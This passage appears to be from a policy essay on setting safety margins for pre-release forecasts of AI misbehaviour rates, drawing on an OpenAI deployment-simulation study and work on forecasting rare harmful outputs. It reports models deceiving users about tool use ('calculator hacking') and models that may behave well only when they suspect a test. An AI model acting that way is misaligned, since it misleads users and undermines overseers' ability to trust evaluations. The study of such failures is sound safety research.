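This assumes that the regulator knows the size of the typical error from a very long record. If it has estimated that error from only 20 releases, it needs a factor of about 5.1, and if from only five, it needs 8.5. If developers are also too optimistic by a factor of two, all these figures double.

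The same formula gives a factor of 17 to cover 99.9% of cases. But that figure depends almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption, because 20 releases contain almost no information about errors that happen once in a thousand. The method can therefore produce a defensible standard factor for common failures, but not for catastrophes, where the rare errors are the ones that matter.

### Forecasts checked against real use

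The closest thing to such a record appears to be OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with one model and had its successor write the next reply. They counted how often those replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools, then counted again in real conversations after the successor's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total.

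This gave 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes across three models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the other two models were retrospective.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. With a fivefold margin, OpenAI would have allowed for 8.5 cases, and with a tenfold margin 17, still less than half the real figure.

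The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

The researchers attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for OpenAI, but it makes a standard factor harder to justify. A factor calibrated on the old method would be too large once OpenAI fixed the simulation, and might then be too small once people used the models for something new. Toxicologists have less of this problem because the differences between rats and people are much more stable.

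Models find the simulation harder to recognise as a test than ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the material from ordinary tests, about 5% of real conversations, and a similar share of simulated ones. A margin based on the simulation's forecasts would therefore be less affected by models that behave well only when they suspect a test.

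An AI model did the grading before and after release, so any kind of misbehaviour it overlooked would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome. The main study also left out business customers and programmers who use OpenAI's models through its coding tools, where agents can do more damage than a chatbot.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. An auditor could therefore check a developer's forecast without seeing its customers' conversations, but would still need the developer to disclose the real rates afterwards.

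For rarer failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests. Most of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to draw out a harmful answer, and the risk from the worst of them grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. The method used samples of 900 requests to predict the risk in samples of 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. A tenfold margin could therefore have been too small for up to 14% of them. The larger samples were also tests rather than real use by people trying to do harm.

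Neither method extends to catastrophes, which are usually too rare to appear in samples of this size. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest simulating a larger share of the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but it might still miss a danger that arises only when a new model gets a tool that no earlier conversation involved.
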